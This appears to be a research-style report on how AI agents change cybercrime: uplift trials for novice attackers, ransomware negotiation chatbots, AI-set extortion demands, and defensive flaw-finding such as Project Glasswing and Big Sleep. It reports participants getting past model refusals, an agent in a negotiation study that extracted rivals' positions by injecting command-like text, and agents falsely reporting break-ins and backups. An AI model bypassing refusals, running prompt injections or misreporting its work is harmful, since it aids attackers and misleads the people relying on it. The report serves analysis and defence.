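In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied 38 novices who made 101 attempts at eight small attack tasks. "Script kiddie" is slang for an unskilled attacker, usually one who runs programs that others have written. Some participants received code from mid-2025 language models, while others had only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.71, so the true gain could plausibly be very small or nearly two steps. They completed more steps than the internet-only group in seven of the eight tasks.

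A second analysis, which compared the results task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with AI code would do better than one without, but the result was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 46% to 72%, and 50% would mean no difference). Che and colleagues also found that, on average, weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to the best. Part of that could be chance, because people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next, whatever help they get.

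The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned a larger trial from RAND, a research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). The participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, attempted three chains of tasks, each representing a complete attack. Those assigned AI used leading models from 2025 as chatbots.

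On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Most of the estimates for completing a whole chain were not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in speed. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Dividing 157 people by both skill and access to AI leaves fairly small groups. The trial therefore provides only weak evidence that beginners gain more, but it doesn't rule out a substantial gain.

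AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them basic knowledge and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. Refusals also slowed some participants. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of this group needed at least three further messages to get past the refusal.

### The same challenges with an agent

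The trial's results went out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running two of Anthropic's 2026 models. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions with no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a program got stuck.

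By the retest, the models had improved, but the division of work had also changed. The human trial had tested whether AI could help beginners carry out an attack, whereas by the retest an agent could carry it out for them. A novice with an agent no longer has to run the commands or describe what went wrong, and so has far fewer chances to fail.

Better models probably account for part of the difference. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate that the length of the security tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would have more than tripled between the August 2025 models in the trial and the April 2026 models in the retest.

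Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges in under an hour. That is a reasonable inference, but their retest included no novices and no control group. They also saw one model use progress that another had left on a target, which saved time and money.

Few studies have observed beginners using agents. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an agent system on contest-style challenges. The student could explore many approaches quickly, but a study of one person with no comparison group can't show how much the agent helped. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) examined 41 players in a live contest, focusing mainly on how they worked with an AI assistant and how much they trusted it.

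Contest results from the training company Hack The Box suggest that beginners may not gain the most from AI. Teams using AI had their biggest advantage, a factor of 3.89, on tasks of medium difficulty. Among the top 5% of teams, the advantage was a factor of 1.69. The company warns that beginners may lack the knowledge to check what an AI system produces. But the contest was not a randomised trial, so the teams may have differed in more than their use of AI.

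AI can also help non-experts defend against attacks. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 people on recognising phishing emails and intrusions. With a language model's help, participants mistook fewer harmless emails for phishing and missed fewer intrusions. Detecting an attack takes different skills from carrying one out, so the result does not show how much AI would help a novice criminal.

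### How closely the tests resemble crime

The attack challenges used deliberately vulnerable systems, so every one had a way in. A criminal attacking a particular company may not find one, but a criminal willing to rob anybody can try thousands of machines until some prove vulnerable, as the French-speaking operator did. The RAND tests therefore model opportunistic attacks on neglected systems better than planned attacks on a well-protected company.

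The trials may have understated what beginners can do. RAND's participants had eight hours, while a criminal can keep trying for weeks, buy tools, ask for advice on forums and choose a model that refuses less. But a trial can also overstate how much AI helps, because a beginner who can already buy a working kit gains less from AI than someone who has only the internet.

The tests also did not require participants to negotiate a ransom, launder the money or avoid arrest, all of which matter to profiting from a break-in. But beginners can already buy many of the other parts of an attack, so an agent that can do an affiliate's work, even if only on poorly protected systems, supplies the main part they lacked. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond, because results from passive targets don't show how a beginner with an agent would fare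 against such defenders.

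## Ransom negotiation by AI, and whether it changes what victims pay

The RAND trial and the retest with an agent stopped at the break-in, but an extortionist earns nothing until a victim agrees to pay. Reaching that agreement usually takes time-consuming negotiation. If agents let one criminal break into many more networks, they will also have many more victims to negotiate with. AI could help by handling more negotiations at once, or by getting more money out of each victim. Some negotiators report that criminals already use it to save time, but there is hardly any evidence that it makes victims pay more.

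### How a negotiation runs

The attackers usually leave a note directing the victim to a private chat site or email address. The victim, often represented by a professional negotiator, asks for proof, and the attackers decrypt a sample file or show that they have particular documents. They demand a sum and set a deadline. The victim can then pay, refuse or make a lower offer. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025), a mathematical study of this stage, notes that victims usually get a chance to bargain, although some earlier models assumed they did not.

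Each side has information the other wants. The victim knows how good its backups are, what each day of closure costs and how much money it could raise. The attackers know which files they copied, whether they have a working key and the lowest payment they would accept. Attackers can learn some of what the victim knows by looking up its finances. Research cited in *Ransomware Negotiation* found that the Conti group often used public information to do this and adjusted its demands to match.

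*Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021) reduces the bargaining to a single counter-offer. The attackers may accept it, or they may react aggressively and abandon the talks, even though they get nothing. An experienced negotiator can estimate this risk from earlier dealings with the same criminals. A company that can't work loses money every day, so holding out for a lower ransom can cost more than it saves.

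An example with invented figures shows how a victim might weigh these risks. Suppose a working key would save a company $1.5 million in lost business, and the attackers want $1 million. Paying at once leaves the company $500,000 better off than refusing. A counter-offer of $400,000 would leave it $1.1 million better off if the attackers accepted, and no better off if they walked away. The counter-offer is worth making if the chance of acceptance is above about 45%. If haggling keeps the company closed for longer, at a cost of $200,000, the chance has to be above about 64%.

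That calculation is about buying a decryption key, which the victim can test on a sample file before paying. Victims have no comparable way to check that stolen data has been deleted, because files are easy to copy and watching the attackers delete one copy doesn't show whether others exist. SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining* quotes Coveware, an incident response company that handles many ransom cases, as finding that paying to suppress stolen data has "de minimis to zero utility".

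The attackers' main reason to keep their word is that future victims may refuse to pay a group known for breaking it, but this reason is weak when groups keep changing their names. *Global Group* (2025), a study by the French security company Intrinsec, followed one promoter on a criminal forum through four ransomware brands in less than two years. Other forum users complained about the changes. The promoter also accused a former programmer of stealing payments, so the criminals could not fully trust one another either.

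### Setting the demand and writing it

Criminals can use AI to study stolen files and decide how much to ask for, to write to victims in a language the criminals don't speak well, or to carry on the conversation with victims. Only the last use requires AI to respond to the victim, but press coverage often calls all three AI negotiation.

GTG-2002, the data extortion operation against at least 17 organisations, is the best-documented case of AI setting demands. The agent analysed the financial data it had stolen and worked out a ransom for each victim. Anthropic's report gives the range as $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although its summary mentions occasional demands above $500,000. The agent put each victim's financial figures and number of employees into the ransom notes, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours.

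The agent also planned other ways to make money from the data, including selling it to other criminals. A victim who paid to have the data deleted could not have found out whether the operator had also carried out one of those plans.

Anthropic says the agent calculated "optimal" ransoms, but does not report whether anyone paid. Without a record of what similar victims had paid, its figures could only be educated guesses.

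Better information about victims could help criminals earn more. Suppose one victim can afford $500,000 and another only $100,000, and a criminal who can't tell them apart demands $500,000 from both. Only the richer victim pays. A criminal who has read both victims' accounts can demand what each can afford and collect $600,000. The average payment falls from $500,000 to $300,000 because the poorer victim now pays too. The real gain would probably be smaller, because poorer victims already make lower offers and attackers often accept them.

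Criminal groups such as Conti studied victims' finances long before they had AI agents, and DragonForce sells analysis of stolen data as a service. AI mainly makes this analysis cheaper.

AI can also help criminals write in a foreign language. Büyükkaya (2025), in *GLOBAL GROUP*, a report for the security company EclecticIQ, expected this to help affiliates who don't speak English deal with victims. This doesn't require an AI agent, since a person can paste a model's text into the chat. Fluent messages may prevent misunderstandings, but they don't give victims a new reason to pay.

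### GLOBAL GROUP's chatbot

GLOBAL GROUP, the newest of the four brands that Intrinsec followed, made the best-known attempt to have AI negotiate with victims. It appeared in June 2025 and offered affiliates up to 85% of each ransom. A video on its leak site advertised AI-powered negotiation and a control panel that affiliates could use on their phones.

Büyükkaya wrote that the chatbot increased psychological pressure on victims and made seven-figure demands easier. But the video was an advertisement for recruits, and the one negotiation he illustrates, in which he wrote that "an affiliate" demanded $1 million within 48 hours, does not show what the chatbot contributed.

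Six days later, another company, Picus Security, published more direct evidence, which Infosecurity Magazine covered in *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims*. A chatbot greeted victims on the negotiation site, where they could upload an encrypted file for a free test while a timer counted down. The transcripts Picus reviewed contained increasingly severe threats to publish data and demands of around $1 million, including one for 9.5 bitcoins. Büyükkaya gives the same bitcoin figure, so the two companies may have seen the same negotiation.

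It is unclear how much of the bargaining the chatbot did. Axios' *Ransomware gangs experiment with AI* attributes the demands to the chatbot, while Büyükkaya attributes the demand in his example to an affiliate. They could both be right if the affiliate chose the sum and the chatbot passed it on. Affiliates could read the conversations, set the deadlines and take over at any time. Picus thought the chatbot reduced their workload and kept talks going in several languages and time zones when nobody was available. None of these accounts describes a case in which the chatbot agreed a price or a victim paid.

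The operation did not last long in its original form. According to Intrinsec, the group claimed no new victims after 20 August 2025, and its leak site went offline. By then the group had claimed more than 30 victims, and it did not seem to have many affiliates. In October its promoter was still announcing a "merger" with another affiliate programme. Intrinsec thought the operation might be profitable, but based this only on the promoter having readily paid about $3,000 to settle a dispute over access to a victim.

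GLOBAL GROUP may still exist. ISACA's *AI driven ransomware fuels rise in new cyberthreat groups* calls it defunct, but the tracking site Ransomware.live's *Global/Global cybernetic collective* page lists 38 victims, the latest from 12 September 2026, and a leak site that was working most of the time in the autumn. The page's heading gives two names, so these may not be the same people. SOCRadar, a rival tracker, lists only four victims in its *Global Group Ransomware Group* profile. The ransomware was certainly still in use after the original leak site went down, because McElligott's *Phorpiex Phishing Campaign Delivers GLOBAL GROUP Ransomware* describes criminals spreading it by mass email in early 2026.

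Even 38 victims in more than a year is few for a ransomware group. The ISACA article nevertheless states that chatbots and similar services made victims more likely to pay. It cites Büyükkaya's report for the chatbot, but that report contains no payment figures.

### What negotiators have met since

Professional negotiators have had different experiences with chatbots. In August 2025, IT Brew's *Ransomware actors pitch automated chatbots* quoted Grayson North, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, who had seen messages that seemed to be written by a language model but had not yet negotiated with a chatbot. He thought criminals were still weighing the benefits against the work of training their own model. James Turgal, a vice-president at the security company Optiv, told IT Brew that a few groups were already using chatbots to negotiate.

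Urosevic's *Cybercriminals turn to AI to negotiate ransomware payments* quotes Paul Caiazzo, chief threat officer at Quorum Cyber, telling an insurance conference in Canada, "We often find that we're initially interacting with an AI chatbot." He said this was a new development over the previous year. The chatbots pose as people and gather information from the victim. A criminal takes over once the ransom passes a certain amount or the talks go on too long.

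If Caiazzo's description is typical, AI handles the opening stage and people still do the difficult bargaining. Such a chatbot could save criminals a lot of time with little effect on what victims pay. But Caiazzo gave no count of cases, and the ISACA article, by a colleague of his at Quorum Cyber, gives no example of a negotiating chatbot other than GLOBAL GROUP's.

People also disagree about what counts as AI. *How AI has changed ransomware negotiations*, an opinion column by Turgal in SC Media, lists several groups as examples of AI-driven negotiation, including LockBit, for its countdown timers and live chat with people posing as support staff, and Black Basta, for its template-like replies. Those features need no language model, and only the entry for GLOBAL GROUP describes an AI chatbot. Victims may not be able to tell the difference, because a prepared script, a person pasting in a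 model's text and a chatbot working on its own can all produce the same message.

### JadePuffer's agent left a note

A July 2026 report described an agent that went further than these chatbots. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reports Sysdig's finding that JadePuffer's operator used agents for most of the attack, including "negotiating with the victim".

Sysdig's first account of the attack does not describe a negotiation. Clark found only a demand, a Bitcoin address and an email address that the agent had left in the victim's database. Clark found no trace of the email address in threat databases, victims' forums or abuse reports. CyberScoop's list of the agent's actions ends with the delivery of the ransom demand.

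Any negotiation would have taken place by email. Sysdig captured the agent's commands on the machines it attacked, so it would not have seen those emails unless the victim or the operator shared them. Sysdig's staff may have told Axios something the company did not publish, but their quotes in Axios do not mention any talks. Most likely, Axios used "negotiating" loosely to mean making a demand. JadePuffer is therefore evidence that an agent can write a ransom note, but not of how one would respond to a counter-offer.

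### Experiments with AI negotiators

Researchers have tested AI negotiators extensively, but in lawful settings. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, an early test platform on which language models bargained with one another in simple games, including an ultimatum game played over several turns.

A much larger experiment came from MIT a year later. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another about 120,000 times. All the agents ran on the same small OpenAI model, so differences in their results came from the instructions and from chance.

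In the final round, the agents negotiated the sale of a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer. The chair sale was only about price, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The rental and the job involved several terms, so both sides could do better by conceding on the terms that mattered less to them. The researchers scored each agent on how much it won for itself, how much the two sides gained together, how satisfied the other side was and how quickly they agreed. They told every agent it could walk away without a deal.

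The researchers used another model to rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and competitiveness). Warm agents reached agreement more often but won less from each one. Dominant agents won more from each agreement, but the joint gain was smaller, and they did not reach agreement significantly more often. These are correlations, because participants chose their own instructions, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written clearer ones.

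The agent that won the most for itself tricked rival models into revealing their bargaining positions by slipping text into the conversation that they treated as commands. It ranked in the bottom 4% for the other side's satisfaction. The overall winner prepared a detailed plan before each negotiation and had protection against rivals extracting it. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, and it did better than 93% of agents on what it won for itself and better than 97% on the other side's satisfaction.

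These results are a poor guide to extortion. Two agents that can't agree on the price of a chair are no worse off than before they met, but a victim who refuses to pay a ransom may face weeks of closure or the publication of private records, because the criminal has arranged it. A ransom also lacks the joint gains available in the rental and job negotiations, since the victim is paying to undo or prevent harm by the criminal.

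Ransom negotiations also differ from the experiment in what follows an agreement. The experiment treated every agreement as final, whereas a ransom victim has to ask whether the key will work and whether the attackers will really delete the data. A company may involve its lawyers, insurers and the police, who may advise against paying however friendly or forceful the messages are. The researchers did test agents against people, in 1,550 negotiations with 259 participants, but the result they report from this part is that people's satisfaction matched that of AI counterparts moderately well (a correlation of 0.54). Satisfaction matters much less to an extortionist who never expects to deal with the victim again than to a landlord who wants a reliable tenant.

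A model can give away its position to an opponent who knows how to trick it. This result probably carries over to ransom negotiation, because it depends on a weakness in the models rather than on what the two sides were bargaining about. It could harm a criminal who uses a chatbot, or a victim who answers with one.

### Whether victims are paying more

Automation could plausibly increase how much criminals collect. Turgal argues that it lets them deal with many victims at once, predict who will pay and adjust their approach during the talks. North's team sometimes appeals to a criminal's sympathy by explaining that the client is a small family business. A chatbot may not respond to that, and might hold out for more money than a person would.

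Coveware's figures, which come from cases the company handles, don't show a clear effect of this kind. In the table, Coveware reported the figures for July to September 2025 and April to June 2026 directly. The other two rows are calculated from the percentage changes it reported.

| Quarter | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | about $1.1 million | about $400,000 |
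| July to September 2025 | $376,941 | $140,000 |
| January to March 2026 | about $680,000 | about $300,000 |
| April to June 2026 | $1,880,612 | $150,000 |

The average payment rose by 176% in the second quarter of 2026, while the median, the middle payment when all are ranked by size, halved. A few very large payments can raise the average even when the median falls. If nine victims pay $150,000 each and a tenth pays $17.5 million, the median is $150,000 and the average is almost $1.9 million.

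Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes the high average to a few large payments for stolen data, mostly in a campaign by the group Silent Ransom against prominent law firms. The group had obtained sensitive legal records by deceiving carefully chosen people. The largest payments therefore have a good explanation that does not involve chatbots.

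The share of victims who pay has been falling. TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* reports that it was 23% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest Coveware had recorded, and 19% where criminals had only stolen data. Coveware credited better support from police, lawyers and security specialists. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* adds that large companies increasingly understand how little they gain by paying to suppress stolen data. GLOBAL GROUP's chatbot was operating during part of that quarter, but it dealt with far too few victims to affect the payment rate.

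Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) gives a different payment rate from Coveware's. In its survey, 48% of victims whose data criminals had encrypted paid the ransom, close to the average for the previous four years. The figure was 72% among local and state governments. Sophos' 48% covers only victims of encryption, who may urgently need a key, while Coveware's overall rate also includes victims whose data was only stolen. Organisations that hire a specialist negotiator such as Coveware may also be less likely to pay. Coveware belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software and benefits when customers believe they can recover without paying.

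Neither percentage measures criminals' total earnings. Blockchain analysts such as Chainalysis estimate totals by adding up the cryptocurrency that reaches wallets they have linked to ransomware groups. They miss payments to unidentified wallets and tend to revise their totals as they identify more. For example, outsiders don't know whether the owner of JadePuffer's Bitcoin address is a criminal. Google Threat Intelligence Group, discussing its outlook for 2026, referred to a "reduction in profits" that might lead some ransomware criminals to look for other ways to make money.

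Criminals can earn more in total even if a smaller share of victims pay. Suppose they attack 1,000 organisations, and 30% pay an average of $200,000, for a total of $60 million. If automation lets them attack 3,000, they would earn $67.5 million even if only 15% paid and the average fell to $150,000. If one criminal with AI agents can do a team's work, the result would look something like this, with more victims and a lower return from each.

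The same pattern can arise without AI. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that Akira attacked a record number of companies in July and August 2025 by exploiting a single software weakness. The group generally asked for less than other groups did and got paid more often than average. An analyst who saw only the jump in victims and the modest demands might have attributed them to AI.

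Payment figures can't show AI's effect on their own because they don't record which criminals used it, or for what. Victims' backups, the legal advice they receive and the mix of criminal groups have also changed over the same period. A fair test would take similar victims of the same group and compare those who dealt with a chatbot to those who dealt with a person.

GLOBAL GROUP probably had too few victims for such a test. If 23% of victims pay, about seven out of 30 would pay. If a chatbot raised the rate to a third, ten would pay, but ten or more would pay about 13% of the time even if the chatbot had no effect. Negotiating firms may eventually have enough cases to make the comparison, if they can tell which conversations were with AI.

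### Answering a chatbot

North mostly advises victims to carry on as usual. He expects his team to send standard messages that the client has approved, and to ask for a list of stolen files or proof that the attackers have a particular file. This matters more when AI is involved, because agents have reported break-ins and backups that did not exist. A test decryption also matters more, because JadePuffer's agent never saved its key, so payment would have bought nothing.

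A chatbot can also make mistakes in the conversation. North says that AI "can't be held accountable" and that its answers can be as unpredictable as a person's. A price the chatbot accepts may not hold, because the affiliate can read the exchange and overrule it. North would therefore probably ask to speak to a human. He joked about commanding a poorly trained chatbot to hand over the key, but does not recommend trying it. A person may be monitoring the chat, and the criminals would still have the data even if the trick worked.

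Turgal wants victims to respond with AI of their own, which could stall attackers, assess their tone, make counter-offers and predict a likely settlement from past cases. Predicting settlements for a human negotiator is much less risky than some of the other tasks, because the model never communicates with the criminals and the negotiator can discard a bad prediction.

Letting a model write directly to the attackers is riskier. To bargain well, it would need the company's maximum payment, and the MIT competition showed that an opponent can trick a model into revealing that kind of information. The model could also make an unapproved offer or tell the attackers that the backups had failed. A company can reduce these risks by keeping its limit out of the model's instructions and having a person approve each message, but using the model then saves less time.

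An AI negotiator may also push for an agreement when the victim would be better off without one. Developers of commercial negotiating agents try to make them reach agreements, and the MIT competition rewarded agents for doing so. But no agreement is often the best result for a victim that has good backups, or that would get only a promise to delete stolen files in return for paying. An agent built to close deals could keep such a victim bargaining over a payment it has no good reason to make.

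## What the same agents do for honest users and defenders

A negotiator who uses a model to predict a ransom settlement needs it to assess the victim's finances quickly and accurately, and so does the criminal on the other side. The strongest case for keeping capable agents widely available starts from this overlap between honest and criminal uses. JadePuffer's agent worked out why a login had failed and fixed the problem within 31 seconds, which is what a company's own administrator would want from an agent. GLOBAL GROUP advertised a chatbot that could talk to victims at any hour and in several languages, as a shop's chatbot does with customers. A developer can train a model to refuse some requests, but it can't remove the ability to write code, run tools and recover from errors without making the agent worse at honest work. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes cybersecurity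 as one of several fields in which better models "can empower attackers and defenders alike".

Criminals choose whom to attack, so every organisation has to defend itself, including schools and small clinics that can rarely hire a security specialist. If an agent can supply skills that a criminal lacks, it can supply them to a school or clinic too. And if developers withdrew their commercial agents, criminals who run open-weight models would still have theirs.

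The strength of this case depends on how much agents help honest users and whether defenders can act on what agents find.

### What happened when a company asked for twice the output

The most reliable evidence on productivity comes from randomised trials of an older kind of tool, an assistant that suggests code as developers type. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Across 4,867 developers, those given the assistant completed 26% more tasks, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more.

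*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. During that time, most of them took up AI tools, chiefly Claude Code, an agent that does much more than suggest the next line of code. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed changes to a program that the company has accepted). By the end of the study, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

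AI may have caused only part of the increase. To estimate its share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, but this may be because productive people use AI more.

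The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The company also set no limit on spending, and its average monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. He and his colleagues therefore consider their result closer to an upper bound than to a typical result.

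### Where the gains shrink

More code does not always mean more software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched records of AI use to the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Code-completion tools raised the number of saved changes by 40%. The increase reached 140% with the addition of agents that work alongside a developer, and 180% with agents that work on their own.

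The increase was much smaller at later stages of software development. MIT Sloan reports 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Quartz (2026), writing about the May version of the study, reports 741% more lines of code but 20% more releases for the latest tools. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

They attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, extra units of one would be useless without more of the other, like left shoes without right ones.

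In a simplified calculation, a value of 0.25 limits how much extra AI effort alone can raise output. Let A and H be the amounts of AI and human effort relative to a starting level of 1, and assume that both matter equally at the start. The standard formula for combining them is output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26%.

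At the company He and colleagues studied, code review was the human step under the most strain. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered much of the rest. The company did not have to undo changes more often, but that measure misses unnoticed faults. Security flaws can stay hidden for years, so faster coding with less human review could create some of the weaknesses that criminals later use.

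Science has a similar bottleneck, because agents can propose explanations faster than laboratories can test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* gives the example of the microbiologist José Penadés, whose team had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. When he described the problem to an AI agent, it returned five possible explanations within two days, with his team's unpublished answer at the top. A laboratory without the team's results would still have had to find out which of the five was right.

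Criminals are also limited by the steps an agent doesn't speed up. If an agent triples the number of networks an extortionist can enter, someone still has to negotiate with the victims and launder the money, so income may grow much more slowly than the number of break-ins.

### Project Glasswing

The best documented use of agents for defense is finding flaws in software. On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public. The partners were to look for weaknesses in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

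According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also searched over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The totals below come from its public count for that work (Anthropic, 2026).

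| Open-source findings by 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by those maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired in the published software | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. No outside firm had checked most of the reports (3,225) before maintainers received them, so some may be false alarms. Repairs were also slow because they take a lot of work. In May, serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting. Maintainers were also dealing with large numbers of poor bug reports that other people had written with AI.

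Companies fixing their own code were much faster. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This is stronger evidence for making such models widely available than the larger totals are, because these defenders did not need a restricted model or a place in Glasswing.

Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier wrote in June that almost nothing had been patched and criticised the company for releasing too little detail. Anthropic has a reasonable motive for secrecy, since describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It partly answers the criticism by publishing a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the details, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that Anthropic has not altered them.

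The fingerprints do not show how many findings matter. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the project's public records in September. He found 202 repaired flaws in the detailed ledger, although the summary page gave 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but he still considers AI very useful for finding them.

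The rate of confirmed findings includes duplicates and real flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Three of the November totals were lower than October's after Anthropic removed duplicates and withdrawn findings. Anthropic also has a commercial interest. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* points out that the company publicises the threat and sells a product for finding and fixing flaws. The count of 629 repairs depends less on judgements of severity than the other totals do, so it is better evidence of what the open-source part of the project has achieved.

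### Big Sleep and the repairs to Chrome

Google has its own agent for finding software flaws, called Big Sleep. In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group combined the agent with intelligence about attackers' plans to find a serious flaw in widely used database software. Attackers already knew about the flaw and were about to use it. Google believes this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped attackers from exploiting a flaw.

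In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) tested how much Big Sleep adds to fuzzing, an older automated method that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Google runs both on one component of its Chrome browser. From April to September 2026, Big Sleep found 45 security flaws that developers later fixed, and the fuzzer found 37. Each method found flaws that the other missed, with an overlap of 25% in those results and about 60% in a separate experiment. Groß could not compare the cost per flaw.

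Chrome's developers use agents for repairs too. Popa and Flynn (2025) introduced CodeMender, a Google agent that fixes flaws automatically, and Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes using it and Big Sleep every day. Models now draft repairs for most of the flaws the Chrome team finds, and developers review the repairs. Two releases in mid-2026 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. One flaw found earlier in the year had existed for over 13 years. In May, the agents caught more than 20 flaws in new code before it reached users.

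A repair prevents an attack only if somebody would otherwise have found and used the flaw, and nobody knows how many of the 1,072 would have led to an attack. Criminals mostly use weaknesses they already know about. But as attackers get better agents, they are more likely to find the remaining flaws themselves, so each early repair is worth more.

Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes Mandiant's investigation into the theft of companies' source code. Whoever held the code could search it for ways to attack those companies. Mandiant's agents searched the same code and found more than 100 verified, serious flaws in two days.

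### A flaw that criminals found first

In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had obtained a program that exploited a software flaw the makers didn't know about. Well-known criminal groups were planning to use the program against many organisations at once. Google told the makers about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the campaign.

Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the program, though it does not believe they used its own model, Gemini. The program's textbook-style explanations and invented severity score suggest that a model wrote it, but a person could still have found the flaw and asked a model for the code. Google adds that the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the software's logic, a kind of error that language models are better at noticing than older tools.

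The attackers would also have needed valid logins, which criminals can buy cheaply, but the case shows that criminals can benefit from the same ability that Glasswing and Big Sleep give defenders. Comparing one criminal discovery with thousands of defensive ones would be misleading, because defenders publish totals, while Google learned of the criminals' flaw only because it discovered their plan. A single flaw in popular software can also cause more damage than hundreds that no attacker ever finds.

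### Why a repair counts only once installed

An attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, while a defender who finds the same flaw has to confirm it, repair it, test the repair, release it and get users to install it. Agents speed up the early steps most, and installation often depends on someone agreeing to restart a computer.

A repair can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. Chrome's code is public, so attackers can read a repair before users receive it. Google calls this delay the patch gap. Ordinary changes to Chrome take weeks to reach most users. Google sends security repairs out sooner and is testing two security releases a week, but users remain exposed until the browser restarts. The AI system that Google found on an attacker's server in November was built to exploit this gap, so *Google Finds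 AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes the danger in terms of unpatched software.

The sooner attackers can turn a security patch into an attack, the more organisations they can reach before those organisations install it. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a program, and each week half of those still exposed install the patch. An attacker who needs two weeks to develop the attack finds 250 organisations unprotected. One who needs a day finds about 900, even though the defenders install the patch at the same rate.

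Finding more flaws can therefore increase the danger for a while, especially for organisations that update slowly. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects software to become harder to attack than ever once developers build these tools into their work, but warns of "a critical window of risk" before then. The long-term prediction is plausible because when a flaw is caught before release, as Chrome's agents caught about 20 in May, users don't have to install a fix and attackers can't learn about the flaw from it.

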